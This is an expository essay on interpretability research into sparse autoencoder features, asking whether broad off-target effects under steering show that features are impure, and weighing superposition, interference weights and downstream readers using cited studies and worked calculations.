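RAVEL covers a few attributes chosen in advance. Off-target effects can appear anywhere in the output, so a broader test would cover the whole vocabulary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI built one in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They reasoned that if a model's computations are sparse, its natural features should be sparse in their effects as well as in their firing.

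They ablate one active feature at one token and record the change in every logit, at that position and later ones, for $T = 16$ positions in all. At each position they subtract the median change, since moving every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, this produces a vector $\delta$ of $V \cdot T$ numbers. The score is

$$\frac{1}{VT}\left(\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_1}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}\right)^2$$

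If $m$ entries change by the same amount and the rest stay at zero, the squared ratio is exactly $m$, so one can read the score as the effective fraction of outputs affected. The score was 10–14% for SAE features in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, compared with 60% for single coordinates of the residual stream. Random vectors would score about 64%.

The features' effects are thus much sparser than those of the model's own coordinates, which gives some support to the idea that features are units of computation. Although 10% of GPT-2's vocabulary is still about 5,000 tokens per position, the score doesn't prove that the effects are scattered, because many tiny changes can raise it. Suppose a position has 50,000 possible tokens, and one logit rises by 5 while half the others rise by 0.01 and half fall by 0.01. Then $\lVert\delta\rVert_1 \approx 505$ and $\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 \approx 30$, for a score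 of about 17%, even though only one token's logit has changed enough to matter.

The score also doesn't measure whether the affected tokens are related in meaning. A feature that raised only "bridge" and "soup" would score extremely well, and better than one that raised hundreds of Arabic tokens. Gao and colleagues mention that the effects they looked at were often interpretable, but they call this anecdotal. Their measurements are compatible with premise 3 being either true or false.

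### Three tests against a supervised dictionary

Makelov and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by choosing a task for which other researchers had already worked out how the model produces its answer. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". The computation depends on three attributes of the sentence: the name that appears once (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of them comes first.

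For each value of each attribute they computed a reference feature. The one for Mary as the answer is the average activation on prompts where the answer is Mary, minus the average over all prompts:

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{answer is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

Adding $u_{\text{Alice}} - u_{\text{Mary}}$ to an activation should make the model answer "Alice" without changing the other two attributes. These reference features worked well, so the researchers used them as the standard for SAEs in three tests.

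The first test is whether the SAE's reconstruction contains what the model needs for the task. One measure is how well the model performs when reconstructions replace its activations, and the other is how much performance drops when the reconstructions are removed. SAEs trained on prompts from this task did well on both measures, while SAEs trained on general web text did not.

In the second test, of control, the researchers edit an activation by removing one SAE feature and adding another. They compare the model's next word after this edit with its next word when they instead insert the activation from a real prompt that differs only in the chosen attribute. They also track how much of the activation the edit replaces, because an SAE with one feature for every combination of names and word order could succeed by overwriting the whole activation, much like the dictionary with one feature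 per city. The original SAE design did markedly worse than the reference features, but two later designs, gated and TopK SAEs, were competitive with them.

The results depended on how the researchers chose the features. In one version they chose the features that brought the activation closest to the target, and in the other they chose those whose firing best matched the attribute. The newer SAEs compared best with the reference features in the first version. Choosing features by what they fire on still gave some control over the attribute, but it was not the best way to find the features that controlled it.

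The third test was whether the features had understandable interpretations that fit their place in the computation. Many did, scoring above 0.8 out of 1 for how well their firing matched a human-defined set of prompts. The researchers describe this part as exploratory.

These results make the demand for confined effects look reasonable, since some SAEs nearly met it. But those SAEs were trained only on prompts for this task, and the TopK SAEs had only three active features per activation. SAEs of the original design were even worse at control when trained on general text, as most SAEs are, than when trained on the task.

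### Features with no effect at all

A feature can also fail to be a unit of computation because it has no effect. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained tiny two-layer transformers on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a fragment of English. The researchers had written the grammars, so they knew which variables a model would plausibly track. They found SAE features for many of these variables. One fired on adjectives (correlation 0.985), and another fired when exactly one more expression would complete a formula (correlation 0.972).

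They then clamped these features to values from minus to plus the largest activation they had observed. Turning up the counter feature should have made the model stop after one more expression. In the examples they report, the formula needed four, one, two or eight more expressions, and the model wrote exactly that many at every clamp value. Clamping the adjective feature had essentially no visible effect on the output's grammar or mix of parts of speech. According to the paper's appendix, most of the features had no causal effect.

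Effect purity requires that a feature change only outputs belonging to one concept. A feature that changes nothing trivially satisfies this condition, so anyone testing for purity has to establish first that the feature has an effect. On RAVEL's measures, a feature with no effect would have perfect isolation and a cause score of zero, whereas a feature with scattered effects can have a high cause score and poor isolation.

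The two failures also have different explanations. A feature may do nothing because no later component responds to its direction, or because the model stores the same information in several places and changing one is not enough. Neither explains why a refusal feature would damage arithmetic. The results from Menon and colleagues are good evidence that a feature can fire on a concept without influencing it, but they do not support premise 3. Their models were also very small, and their clamps were mild compared with those of Templeton and colleagues, who set the bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation.

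The same researchers then added a term to the SAE's training loss that rewards features for changing the output in a regular way. For a pair of similar tokens, they blended the two sets of feature activations and penalised any difference between the resulting logits and the same blend of the two original outputs. Turning up the new adjective feature shifted the mix of parts of speech as predicted. Unsurprisingly, the text also quickly became ungrammatical, because the clamp applies the same push at every word, whether or not the grammar allows it.

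### Effects that depend on the rest of the network

One objection to premise 2 of the argument from function to meaning is that an effect depends on both the feature and the rest of the network, so it seems wrong to count it as part of what the feature stands for. Under the first-order rule, the change in a later quantity $u$ is about $\alpha\, \nabla u(h) \cdot d$, where $d$ comes from the SAE and $\nabla u$ comes from the rest of the model. Further training can change $\nabla u$ while $d$ stays the same. Tam's partisan feature may be an example, since adding the same direction made the base model's output dismissive of diversity programmes but left the assistant version's output balanced. If effects are part of meaning, the direction's meaning changed when Meta trained the assistant.

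Defenders of the argument can accept this and reply that explaining behaviour requires a fact about the feature and the network together. Someone who explains a refusal by pointing to an active refusal feature is claiming that this network, with its existing connections, would have answered differently without that feature. Huang and colleagues make a practical version of this point in their study of neurons, arguing that people who use explanations to decide which parts of a model to edit need explanations that hold up under intervention.

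The reply is convincing about explanation and control, but it does not establish premise 3. A feature with scattered effects is a poor tool for explaining or controlling this particular network, but either the feature or the network could be responsible for the scatter. Finding out which requires keeping the network fixed and looking for other directions that do better, as Chaudhary and Geiger did with DAS. In the same layer of the same model, DAS changed the country 94% of the time and kept the continent 93% of the time, so the later layers do not force the two to change together. This is evidence against the SAEs' features, but it does not prove that a single direction could do as well, because the DAS subspace for the country took up about three quarters of the activation's dimensions.

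In other cases the scattered effects seem to come from the model itself. Huang and colleagues tried five supervised methods on Llama 2 7B, and none could cleanly separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. They treat such failures as information about how the model organises its knowledge. When two attributes are that closely tied, a feature that changes both is not evidence against the SAE. Abortion and immigration may be tied in this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, where plain prompts about one topic also changed answers on the other.

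## The view that superposition spreads the effect of a pure feature

Scattered effects could also come from superposition. Feature directions overlap, so adding one to the activations also adds a little of many others. On this view, turning up a feature that represents only refusal can still disturb arithmetic, because its direction overlaps with those the model uses for arithmetic. If this is right, premise 3, which infers from scattered effects that a feature is mixed, fails.

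The view needs an account of what a feature's effects would have been without the overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network in superposition noisily simulates a larger, sparser network with the same features and no interference. On this account, a feature is pure if turning it up in the larger network would change only outputs that belong to its concept. Any further effects in the real network are a by-product of fitting the features into fewer dimensions. Nobody has the larger network for a real language model, so researchers have to infer which effects are by-products.

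### Why overlaps usually do little harm

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. If every direction $d_i$ has length one, the network's estimate of feature $i$ is

$$\hat{x}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, x_j - t\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the feature's true value, the sum is the interference from all the other features, and $t$ is a learned threshold. When feature $i$ is absent and the interference stays below $t$, the ReLU removes the interference by returning exactly zero. Whether the interference stays below $t$ depends on how many other features are active.

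Suppose a model has 2,304 dimensions, as Google's Gemma 2 2B does, and 65,536 features with random directions, each of which fires when its input exceeds 1. The overlap between two random directions of length one is close to normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304} = 1/48$, or about 0.02.

If ten features are active at strength 3, their contributions to any other feature partly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of $3\sqrt{10}/48 \approx 0.2$. The threshold is then five standard deviations away, and the expected number of features that fire by mistake, out of more than 65,000, is about 0.01. If a hundred features are active at strength 3, the standard deviation is 0.625, the threshold is only 1.6 standard deviations away, and about 3,600 features fire by mistake. So superposition causes few mistaken activations as long as few features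 are active at once.

A cleverer arrangement of the directions would hardly help. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, build on a standard result that $F$ directions in $d$ dimensions have a mean squared overlap of at least

$$\frac{F - d}{d\,(F - 1)}$$

For the example, this gives a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.0205, and random directions already achieve 0.0208. A model can therefore vary which pairs of features overlap, but it can barely reduce the total overlap below that of random directions.

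### Turning one feature up

Steering changes the calculation because it makes a single contribution very large. Suppose all other features start at zero and an experimenter adds one feature's direction at strength $\alpha$. Each other feature then receives $\alpha$ times its overlap with the steered one, and it fires if that overlap exceeds $1/\alpha$.

| Steering strength | Overlap needed to fire | In standard deviations | Expected number of other features that fire |
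|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 2.4 | 540 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 1.2 | 7,500 |

The largest of 65,535 random overlaps is usually about 0.09, so at strength 10 even the nearest neighbour typically stays just under the threshold. At strength 20, hundreds of features cross it. One feature at strength 30 creates as much noise as a hundred features at strength 3, because the squares of the strengths add up ($30^2 = 100 \times 3^2$). Strong steering therefore causes the same kind of interference as having many features active at once, which superposition depends on avoiding.

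The 7,500 extra features that fire at strength 40 may do less damage than their number suggests. They are barely on, with an average input of about 1.4 against 40 for the steered feature, and their effects on later layers may partly cancel. But features in real text do not all start at zero, as they do in the example. One that already has an input of 0.9 needs an overlap of only 0.01 to fire at strength 10, and nearly a third of random directions have that much. A feature just above the threshold, at 1.1, is equally likely to switch off. This suggests that interference would do the most damage to the computation the model is currently performing, which on a mathematics test is arithmetic.

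The results from Phi-3 Mini partly fit this view. The damage was slight at low clamp values and rose steeply between 10 and 12. In the example, the expected number of unwanted features also rises steeply, from 0.05 at 10 to 2 at 12. This is weak support, because the units are not comparable and any mechanism with thresholds would produce a steep curve. Clamping the model's Western philosophy feature could also do as much damage as clamping its refusal feature, which fits because damage from random overlap does not depend on a feature's topic.

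But if overlap were random, every feature should do nearly the same damage at the same strength. In the example, a feature's squared overlaps with all the others add up to about 28.4, and this total varies between features by less than 1%. Yet in Phi-3 Mini, one refusal feature did far more damage to school mathematics than another at the same clamp value. Random directions are unlikely to produce a gap that large. Either some features in real dictionaries have much closer neighbours than others, or something besides overlap contributes to the difference.

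### Crowding in real dictionaries

Most pairs of features in trained dictionaries look roughly perpendicular. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that in standard SAEs for vision models, the distribution of overlaps peaks sharply at zero. Borobia and colleagues measured the average cross-talk in 40 released weight matrices, 24 of them SAE decoders, using the best linear readout for each matrix. In all 40, cross-talk exceeded the theoretical minimum by more than it did in random matrices of the same shape, but the excess was only about 0.6% to 20%. SAEs trained on a copy of a language model with random weights were within 0.7% of the minimum, so most of the excess seems to reflect what real models learn.

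An average like this can be low even when many features have close neighbours. Borobia and colleagues give the extreme case of a dictionary made of several copies of the same set of perpendicular directions. Its average cross-talk is exactly at the minimum, yet every feature has a perfect duplicate. For steering, the relevant measure is how close a feature's own neighbours are.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, measured how much features overlap with their nearest neighbours in public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. The overlaps were well above what random directions would give, and in some dictionaries between 10 and 100 features had an overlap above 0.97. These extreme pairs are probably artifacts of training, since in the one dictionary they checked, the neighbour in each such pair never fired in over 250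 million tokens.

Milder crowding probably matters more. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares 22 features that detect words beginning with "a" or with a pair of letters such as "ac". In a dictionary of 32,768 features, the median overlap between them was 0.14, about seven times the typical size in the random example. With a firing threshold of 1, steering one of them at strength 7 would set off about half of the others. In a dictionary of 131,072 features, the median was 0.008. Overlap therefore depends on the dictionary as well as the model, and a feature that sets off others in one SAE might have a counterpart in a larger SAE that overlaps less with its neighbors.

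Crowding of this kind would make some features much worse to steer with than others, and Duan uses decoder geometry, among other statistics, to predict side effects. Neighbouring features also tend to be related in meaning, partly because overlap between concepts that occur together can help a network, as Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*.

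Overlap matters in ordinary text only when both features are active. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore multiply three quantities:

$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\, \pi_{ij}\, M_{ij}$$

$\rho_{ij}$ is the overlap between two decoder directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is how often the two features fire together, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their activations when they do. Suppose $M_{ij}$ is 25 for each of two pairs. A pair with an overlap of 0.3 that fires together on one token in a million has an interference of 0.0000075. A pair with an overlap of 0.02 that fires together on one token in a hundred has an interference of 0.005, over 600 times as much.

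Costa and Tolooshams trained SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small open model. During training, the squared overlap across the whole dictionary rose, while the squared interference fell from its peak. They say this happens because training separates features that often fire together and does much less to separate the rest. They call the overlap between features that never fire together "unrealized".

They did not study steering, and they caution that their measure alone does not show how a model behaves. Still, the result suggests a weakness that steering would expose. Steering can turn on a feature in a text where it would never normally fire, alongside features that training had little reason to separate it from. If the model's own features follow the same pattern as the SAE's, the pairs that overlap most are disproportionately those that only steering activates together.

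### An attempt to reduce the overlap

If overlap causes off-target effects, then making the directions closer to perpendicular should reduce them. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, worked out how large the benefit could be and then tried it. In a simplified linear model, they bounded the gap between the effect of an intervention and the effect it would have had without interference. The part of the bound that comes from the intervention grows with

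$$\delta^2 \sum_{k \neq j} (d_k \cdot d_j)^2$$

where $\delta$ is the strength and $d_j$ is the direction of the feature they change. Quadrupling the strength multiplies this by 16, and halving every overlap divides it by 4. It is an upper limit, so the true gap can be much smaller.

They took a 65,536-feature SAE for the middle of Gemma 2 2B and trained it further with a penalty on overlaps. They then inserted it into the model and fine-tuned the model around it, so that all information had to pass through the SAE. They tested 12 features for male first names on 30 school mathematics problems about male characters. Whenever the feature for the original name became active, they switched it off and turned on the feature for a different name. Ideally, the answer would use the new name and keep the same reasoning.

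The strictest penalty raised the share of answers with the correct new name from 62.2% to 74.9%. The two measures of spill-over changed much less. The share of the original answer's wording that survived rose from 76.3% to 77.3%, and the measured shift in the answer's mix of active features fell from 0.222 to 0.214. Two milder penalties did worse than no penalty on both measures. Accuracy on the mathematics did not differ significantly at any setting.

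This is the closest thing to a direct test of the superposition view, and it supports the view only modestly. Less overlap made the intended effect more reliable but hardly changed the unintended ones, perhaps partly because swapping names did not hurt the reasoning even without the penalty. Applying the same method to a feature that does serious damage, such as the refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, would be more informative. The researchers also fine-tuned the model, which may account for some of the improvement.

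### Interference weights

Connections between layers can overlap just as features within a layer do. If an early layer and a later layer both store their features in superposition, the stream between them has too few dimensions to set each virtual weight separately. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this weight superposition. It produces interference weights, which are connections that exist because of the compression and do not help the model.

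Their first toy model passes 100 features, each active 2% of the time, through 20 dimensions and tries to recover them. Ideally each feature would connect only to itself, with 100 useful weights and 9,900 zeros, but this is impossible in 20 dimensions. If all 100 directions have length one, the unwanted weights have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.2.

The researchers then trained a second copy from a different random starting point and compared the two sets of weights. The real weights, which help the model recover its features, were clearly positive in both copies. The interference weights in one copy were independent of those in the other. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, while the interference weights became more structured but still differed. This is a good reason to treat interference weights as accidents of a particular training run rather than something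 the model learned from its data. Interference in language models need not be wholly arbitrary, however. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) found that unrelated features that overlap interfere in similar ways across models.

Olah and colleagues offer two definitions of an interference weight. The first is the difference between a weight and the value it would have in the ideal, uncompressed network. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it does not make the model's predictions worse. The second is easier to apply to a real model, because nobody knows the ideal weights. In a second toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so a size cut-off would not cleanly separate them, though it would be even easier to apply. The researchers describe all of this as very preliminary and ask readers to hold it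 with low confidence.

An interference weight changes the output just as any other weight of the same size would, so someone steering a model cannot easily ignore it. Olah and colleagues accept that these weights are real in this sense, but they suggest, without being fully convinced, that alignment research might be able to ignore them.

### Measuring them in a small language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary text and code. The model has a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. To get interpretable parts, they described its MLP layer with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that uses a dictionary of sparse features to predict a layer's output from its input. They then multiplied out the connections between tokens,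 positions, features and logits, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

They scored the weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change without it, averaged over about 537 million tokens. Its helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Helpfulness takes a lot of compute to measure, and they used samples for much of the analysis.

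For a weight $w$ that runs from a source with activation $s$ to the logit of a token with probability $p$, the effectiveness is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p\,(1-p)\big]$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the token is very unlikely. With $w = 1$ and $s = 1$, a weight to a token with a probability of one in ten scores 0.045, while an equal weight to a token with a probability of one in a million scores 0.0000005. Logits have no threshold to filter out interference, but a small change to the logit of a very unlikely token makes almost no difference to the result.

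The note's main example comes from the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to a logit goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make predictions worse, but it barely does, because other parts of the model push the "utions" logit down. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN".

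Most of the model's virtual weights contributed little. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, from about 3.4, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. The larger increase means the model gave the correct next token a probability about 7% lower, on a geometric average. Large weights were not reliably important. A feature for Chinese text had large weights to the right characters, and these were helpful. But the largest weights of a feature that fires on word endings in European languages, especially French, went to tokens in Arabic script and were ineffective and harmful.

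### From ordinary text to steering

Turner and colleagues did not steer the model, so the following is an inference from their results. The activation $s$ and the probability $p$ in the formula are averages over ordinary text, where a source is active only in its usual contexts. Steering can turn the source on in other contexts, at a higher strength and when different tokens are candidates. A connection that never matters on ordinary text could then change the output.

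A feature might have a weight of 1 to a token that is always implausible when the feature is active, with a probability of one in a million. At an activation of 1, the weight raises that probability to 2.7 in a million. But if an experimenter adds the feature at strength 5 to a text where the token already has a probability of one in ten, the token's logit rises by 5. This multiplies its odds by about 148 and, if nothing else changes, raises its probability to 94%.

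The French feature may be an example of this. Because the model has only one layer and no normalisation, adding the feature's direction to the MLP's output would raise each logit by exactly the steering strength times the virtual weight. Tokens in Arabic script would rise the most. A researcher who saw only the feature's activating texts would expect it to promote French, while one who saw only the steered logits might conclude that it represents both languages. On the superposition view, both would be wrong about the feature's effects, because the link to Arabic is an accident that the model never uses.

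Much larger models also seem to have many dormant connections of this sort. Turner and colleagues mention earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found that many virtual weights went unused across millions of tokens because the features they connect never fired together. That work suggested these were interference weights but did not test the idea.

### Whether interference is strong enough

The same note contains the best argument against this explanation. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and in each family of connections the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the helpful ones together lowered the loss about 13 times as much as the harmful ones raised it. If interference has so little influence on predictions, it may be too weak to explain the large loss of accuracy in Phi-3 Mini.

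A defender of the superposition view can answer that these scores describe ordinary text, where training keeps interference under control. Turner and colleagues remark that training puts little pressure on weights whose effects barely reach the output. The superposition view would therefore predict low effectiveness in normal use, and the same weights could still have large effects when someone turns a feature up out of context. This answer shows that the explanation could still be right, but it provides no evidence for it. A fairly easy test would be to steer the features of the one-layer model and check whether the unexpected outputs are the ones that interference weights connect to those features.

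The results from Claude 3 Sonnet are harder to explain by accidental overlap. Steering with the anti-abortion feature shifted answers on immigration at strengths that left general knowledge almost intact. Thousands of small random overlaps would be more likely to make answers erratic across many subjects than to shift one related subject far in the politically expected direction. Overlap could still be involved if the directions for the two topics lie close together, but that closeness probably reflects a learned association, so the shift on immigration would not be an accident of compression. Accidental interference is a more natural explanation for the general loss of accuracy under strong steering, because the affected subjects have no apparent connection with the feature.

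## The view that many later parts of the model read the same feature

A feature can also have wide effects because many later parts of the model use it. If training has given those parts weights that read the feature's decoder direction, turning the feature up will change many outputs, even if it represents only one concept. On this view, Premise 3, the inference from scattered effects to mixed meaning, fails even without accidental overlap.

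### A feature for France

Imagine a feature that fires only on mentions of France. The model could use it to answer questions about the country's capital, its language and its currency, with a separate downstream reader for each. In a simplified picture, reader $m$ responds to an input direction $r_m$ and adds an output vector $o_m$ to the stream. A gate $g_m(c)$ between 0 and 1 stands for everything in the context $c$ that determines whether the reader is in use, such as where an attention head is attending. Steering with the feature's direction $d$ at strength $\alpha$ then changes the logit of a token $y$ by about

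$$\Delta_y(c) \approx \alpha \sum_m g_m(c)\,(r_m \cdot d)\,(o_m \cdot u_y)$$

where $u_y$ is the unembedding vector for $y$. Suppose that both inner products are 1 for each reader's own answer, and that each gate opens only for the right kind of question. At $\alpha = 4$, "Paris" rises by 4 in a question about the capital, "French" by 4 in one about the language, and "euro" by 4 in one about the currency. One direction has produced three different effects, and none of them appears in the other two contexts.

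An accidental response would add a term of the same form. A component that responds to some other feature has a nonzero $r_m \cdot d$ whenever the two features' directions overlap, so the size of the response does not show whether it is accidental. A learned reader differs in that its response improves the model's predictions on ordinary text, a property that *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* calls helpfulness.

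The France example explains why a feature's effect might be broad, but "Paris", "French" and "euro" all belong to France, so the feature still has effect purity. The example does not explain wrong answers on other subjects. These may occur because the readers respond to the feature as usual in a text where it does not belong. If an experimenter turns up the France feature while the model is answering a question about Japan, the capital reader may promote "Paris". A general-knowledge test would record this as a loss of accuracy, even though every component responded as it was trained to.

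The refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini is harder to explain this way. This view requires a later component that normally uses the refusal feature for something useful, but disrupts arithmetic when the feature is activated during a calculation. Attention heads that attend less to the details of a request once the model is going to refuse it would fit, because a refusal depends on few of those details while a calculation depends on all of them. This is speculation, and O'Brien and colleagues did not look for such a component.

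### Attention heads that extract different facts about one subject

Research on how models recall facts has found readers much like those in the France example. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes an attention head in layer 9 that maps countries to their capitals. The researchers multiplied a country's representation by the weights that determine what the head writes, converted the result into logits, and found correct capitals among the top five tokens. The weights produced some capitals even from a country's embedding, before any layer had processed it. The head was active mainly on prompts about countries and inactive in the other tasks they tried.

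In *InversionView* (2024), a study of what information individual activations carry, one attention head extracted a person's profession while another extracted the same person's language or nationality. Most of the 25 heads in the study, however, moved whatever was most important about the subject rather than one particular kind of attribute.

The most relevant result for steering comes from *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), which describes attention heads that extract the sport a person plays, the country a thing is in, or the university where someone is a professor. On prompts about Michael Jordan, several of these heads attended to his name regardless of the question, so they often extracted facts irrelevant to it. If a feature for Jordan feeds such a head, turning it up could promote "basketball" in an answer about his nationality, an effect that looks off-target but comes from the model's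 ordinary processing.

However, these studies examined the whole representation of a subject, which consists of many dictionary features. The head that extracts capitals and the head that extracts languages might depend on different features. The studies are therefore good evidence that several parts of the model read the representation of the same subject, but they don't show that those parts read the same feature.

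### Measuring how a feature's effect varies

Hoang and colleagues measured the effects of individual features across many contexts. They used three SAEs (ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka), each with 65,536 features, on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each context in which a feature fired, they ablated the feature from the SAE's reconstruction and recorded the change in logits. Up to 64 of these changes form a cloud of points that shows how the feature's effect varies.

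Each ablation of a feature removes a vector along the same decoder direction, and only the vector's length changes, depending on how strongly the feature fires. If the resulting logit changes point in different directions, the difference must come from the later layers and the other information they are processing.

To test whether a feature has one shared direction of effect, they scale each logit change to length one, giving vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, and average the cosines between all pairs:

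$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

A feature with at least eight usable contexts counts as having one direction if $C$ is at least 0.80. The threshold is demanding. Suppose each change consists of a part of length $a$ that is the same in every context and a part of length $b$ that is at right angles to everything else. Then $C = a^2/(a^2+b^2)$, which reaches 0.80 only when $a$ is at least twice $b$. The France feature above has no common part and would score zero.

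Features that fail this test can still have an orderly effect. The researchers check whether the changes lie along one line in opposite directions, form a few distinct clusters, or stay within a subspace of a few dimensions. They call a set of changes diffuse if it spreads over many dimensions, and undefined if no description has enough support.

### Values and pointers

Hoang and colleagues expected the shape of the cloud to depend on what a feature is for. They call a feature value-like if it carries fixed information and pointer-like if it supports an operation. The terms come from programming, where a variable can hold a value or a pointer, the address of a value stored elsewhere.

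Their simplest pointer-like task is copying. A prompt contains a string of random words, such as "attorney impair georgia all berry", followed by "enlarged". When the string appears again at the end of the prompt, the model should answer "enlarged". Each prompt uses different words and a different answer.

They also used three other tasks. In Word Content, the prompt assigns an arbitrary label to each set of trigger words, and the model has to find the triggers among distractors and give the label. PrOntoQA uses rules about invented categories, such as "every storpist is a stopin". The last task is translation from a few examples, which the researchers consider a mixed case because it also uses vocabulary the model learned in training. They selected features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples and on a similar share of the queries within most groups of prompts. Their value-like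 features were those that a trained mask had selected for changing a city's country in the RAVEL benchmark.

A feature can be active during a task without contributing to it, so each task's pointer-like features were removed together and accuracy was measured. The clearest case is Word Content, where removing nine TopK features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine random features that fired about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6% on average. Removing the selected features lowered accuracy more than removing random ones in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, but sometimes only slightly more. For example, removing the five ReLU features for copying left accuracy at 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for random sets.

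Based on the overlap the researchers report, four of the five TopK features selected for copying were also among the nine selected for Word Content. This suggests that a single feature can serve more than one task, though both tasks require the model to find something earlier in the prompt and output an associated word.

### How rarely the effects share one direction

The table gives the shapes of the effect clouds. The first row combines all four tasks and all three SAEs, so a feature selected for two tasks counts twice. The other rows include only value-like features with enough usable contexts.

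| Features | Number | One direction | Few dimensions | Diffuse | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like | 239 | 3 | 3 | 74 | 159 |
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 (14.0%) | 1,860 | 4,760 |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 (36.3%) | 277 | 441 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 (30.3%) | 452 | 759 |

A single shared direction is rare, at about 1% or less in every row. This is evidence against describing a feature's effect with one fixed vector of logit changes. The result is less surprising if later components use the feature differently in different contexts, as the components that read the France feature do. Hoang and colleagues give a similar hypothetical example, in which removing a France feature raises "Japan" in one prompt and shifts the model towards "Spanish" in another.

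Excluding undefined cases, between 36% and 58% of value-like features had effects confined to a few dimensions, compared with 4% of pointer-like features. Part of this gap could come from how the researchers chose the features. A pointer-like feature had to be active on nearly every example of a task, and the correct answers to those examples differ widely. A feature selected for its role in changing countries may fire on only a few examples, and their answers may be similar.

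The study covers one layer of one model with about two billion parameters, using highly structured prompts. Of the 19,382 value-like features selected, 8,750 had too few usable contexts to analyse, and more than half of the rest were classed as undefined. The researchers therefore restrict their claims to the features whose effects had an identifiable shape. They also point out that logits combine the effects of every later layer, so a feature's effect might be narrow in the next layer and become diffuse only after that. Repeating the measurement layer by layer could show where this happens.

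### Why a varying effect can still be one function

A low value of $C$ does not prove that a feature is impure. A feature that only supported copying would score close to zero, because removing it would make a different word less likely in each prompt. A feature that mixed many unrelated functions could get the same score.

Hoang and colleagues warn that even a cloud with several well-separated directions need not mean the feature has several meanings, because the separation could also reflect different prompt templates or token positions.

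A better test would describe each effect in relation to its context. For a copying feature, this means checking whether removing it makes the model less likely to produce the correct word for each prompt. The joint ablations do something similar for whole sets of features, because the researchers measure accuracy against each prompt's own answer. The ablations do not establish what each feature in a set contributes, and the researchers do not claim that every feature is necessary.

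Effects can also vary with position inside a single text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Turning those features down and turning up a feature for "green" changed the final word when the researchers did it at the line break, but had no effect at the other tokens they tried. The intervention would look weak and inconsistent if averaged over all positions, even though it had a clear effect that fits the features' meaning at the one position where later components use the planned word.

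A feature whose effects vary with context can still count as having a single function, but only if someone can specify in advance what its effect should be in each context. This is easy for copying, since the prompt determines the answer. For a feature labelled "anti-abortion", it is much less clear which answers about immigration a single function should produce.

### Overlap that helps the model

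Later parts of the model can also read the same feature because the concepts they respond to tend to occur together. Prieto and colleagues argue that some overlap between directions is useful, whereas the superposition view treats it as a drawback of compression. They trained a small autoencoder to compress lists of the words that appear in passages of Wikipedia, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, and then recover which words were present. The true features are known in this setup, so it is easy to see how one word affects the estimate of another.

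When words are unrelated, the interference between them is only noise, but when they are correlated, it can carry information. The cleanest case is a network without a ReLU, on data that vary along no more directions than the network has dimensions. There Prieto and colleagues show that the interference is exactly

$$\sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\,x_j = (1 - \lVert w_i\rVert^2)\,x_i$$

where $w_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $x_i$ is the feature's value, measured from its average. If $\lVert w_i\rVert^2$ is 0.4, the feature supplies 40% of its own estimate, and the words that usually accompany it supply the other 60%. The network can then use shorter vectors, which is why this arrangement is more common when training penalises large weights or when there are few dimensions.

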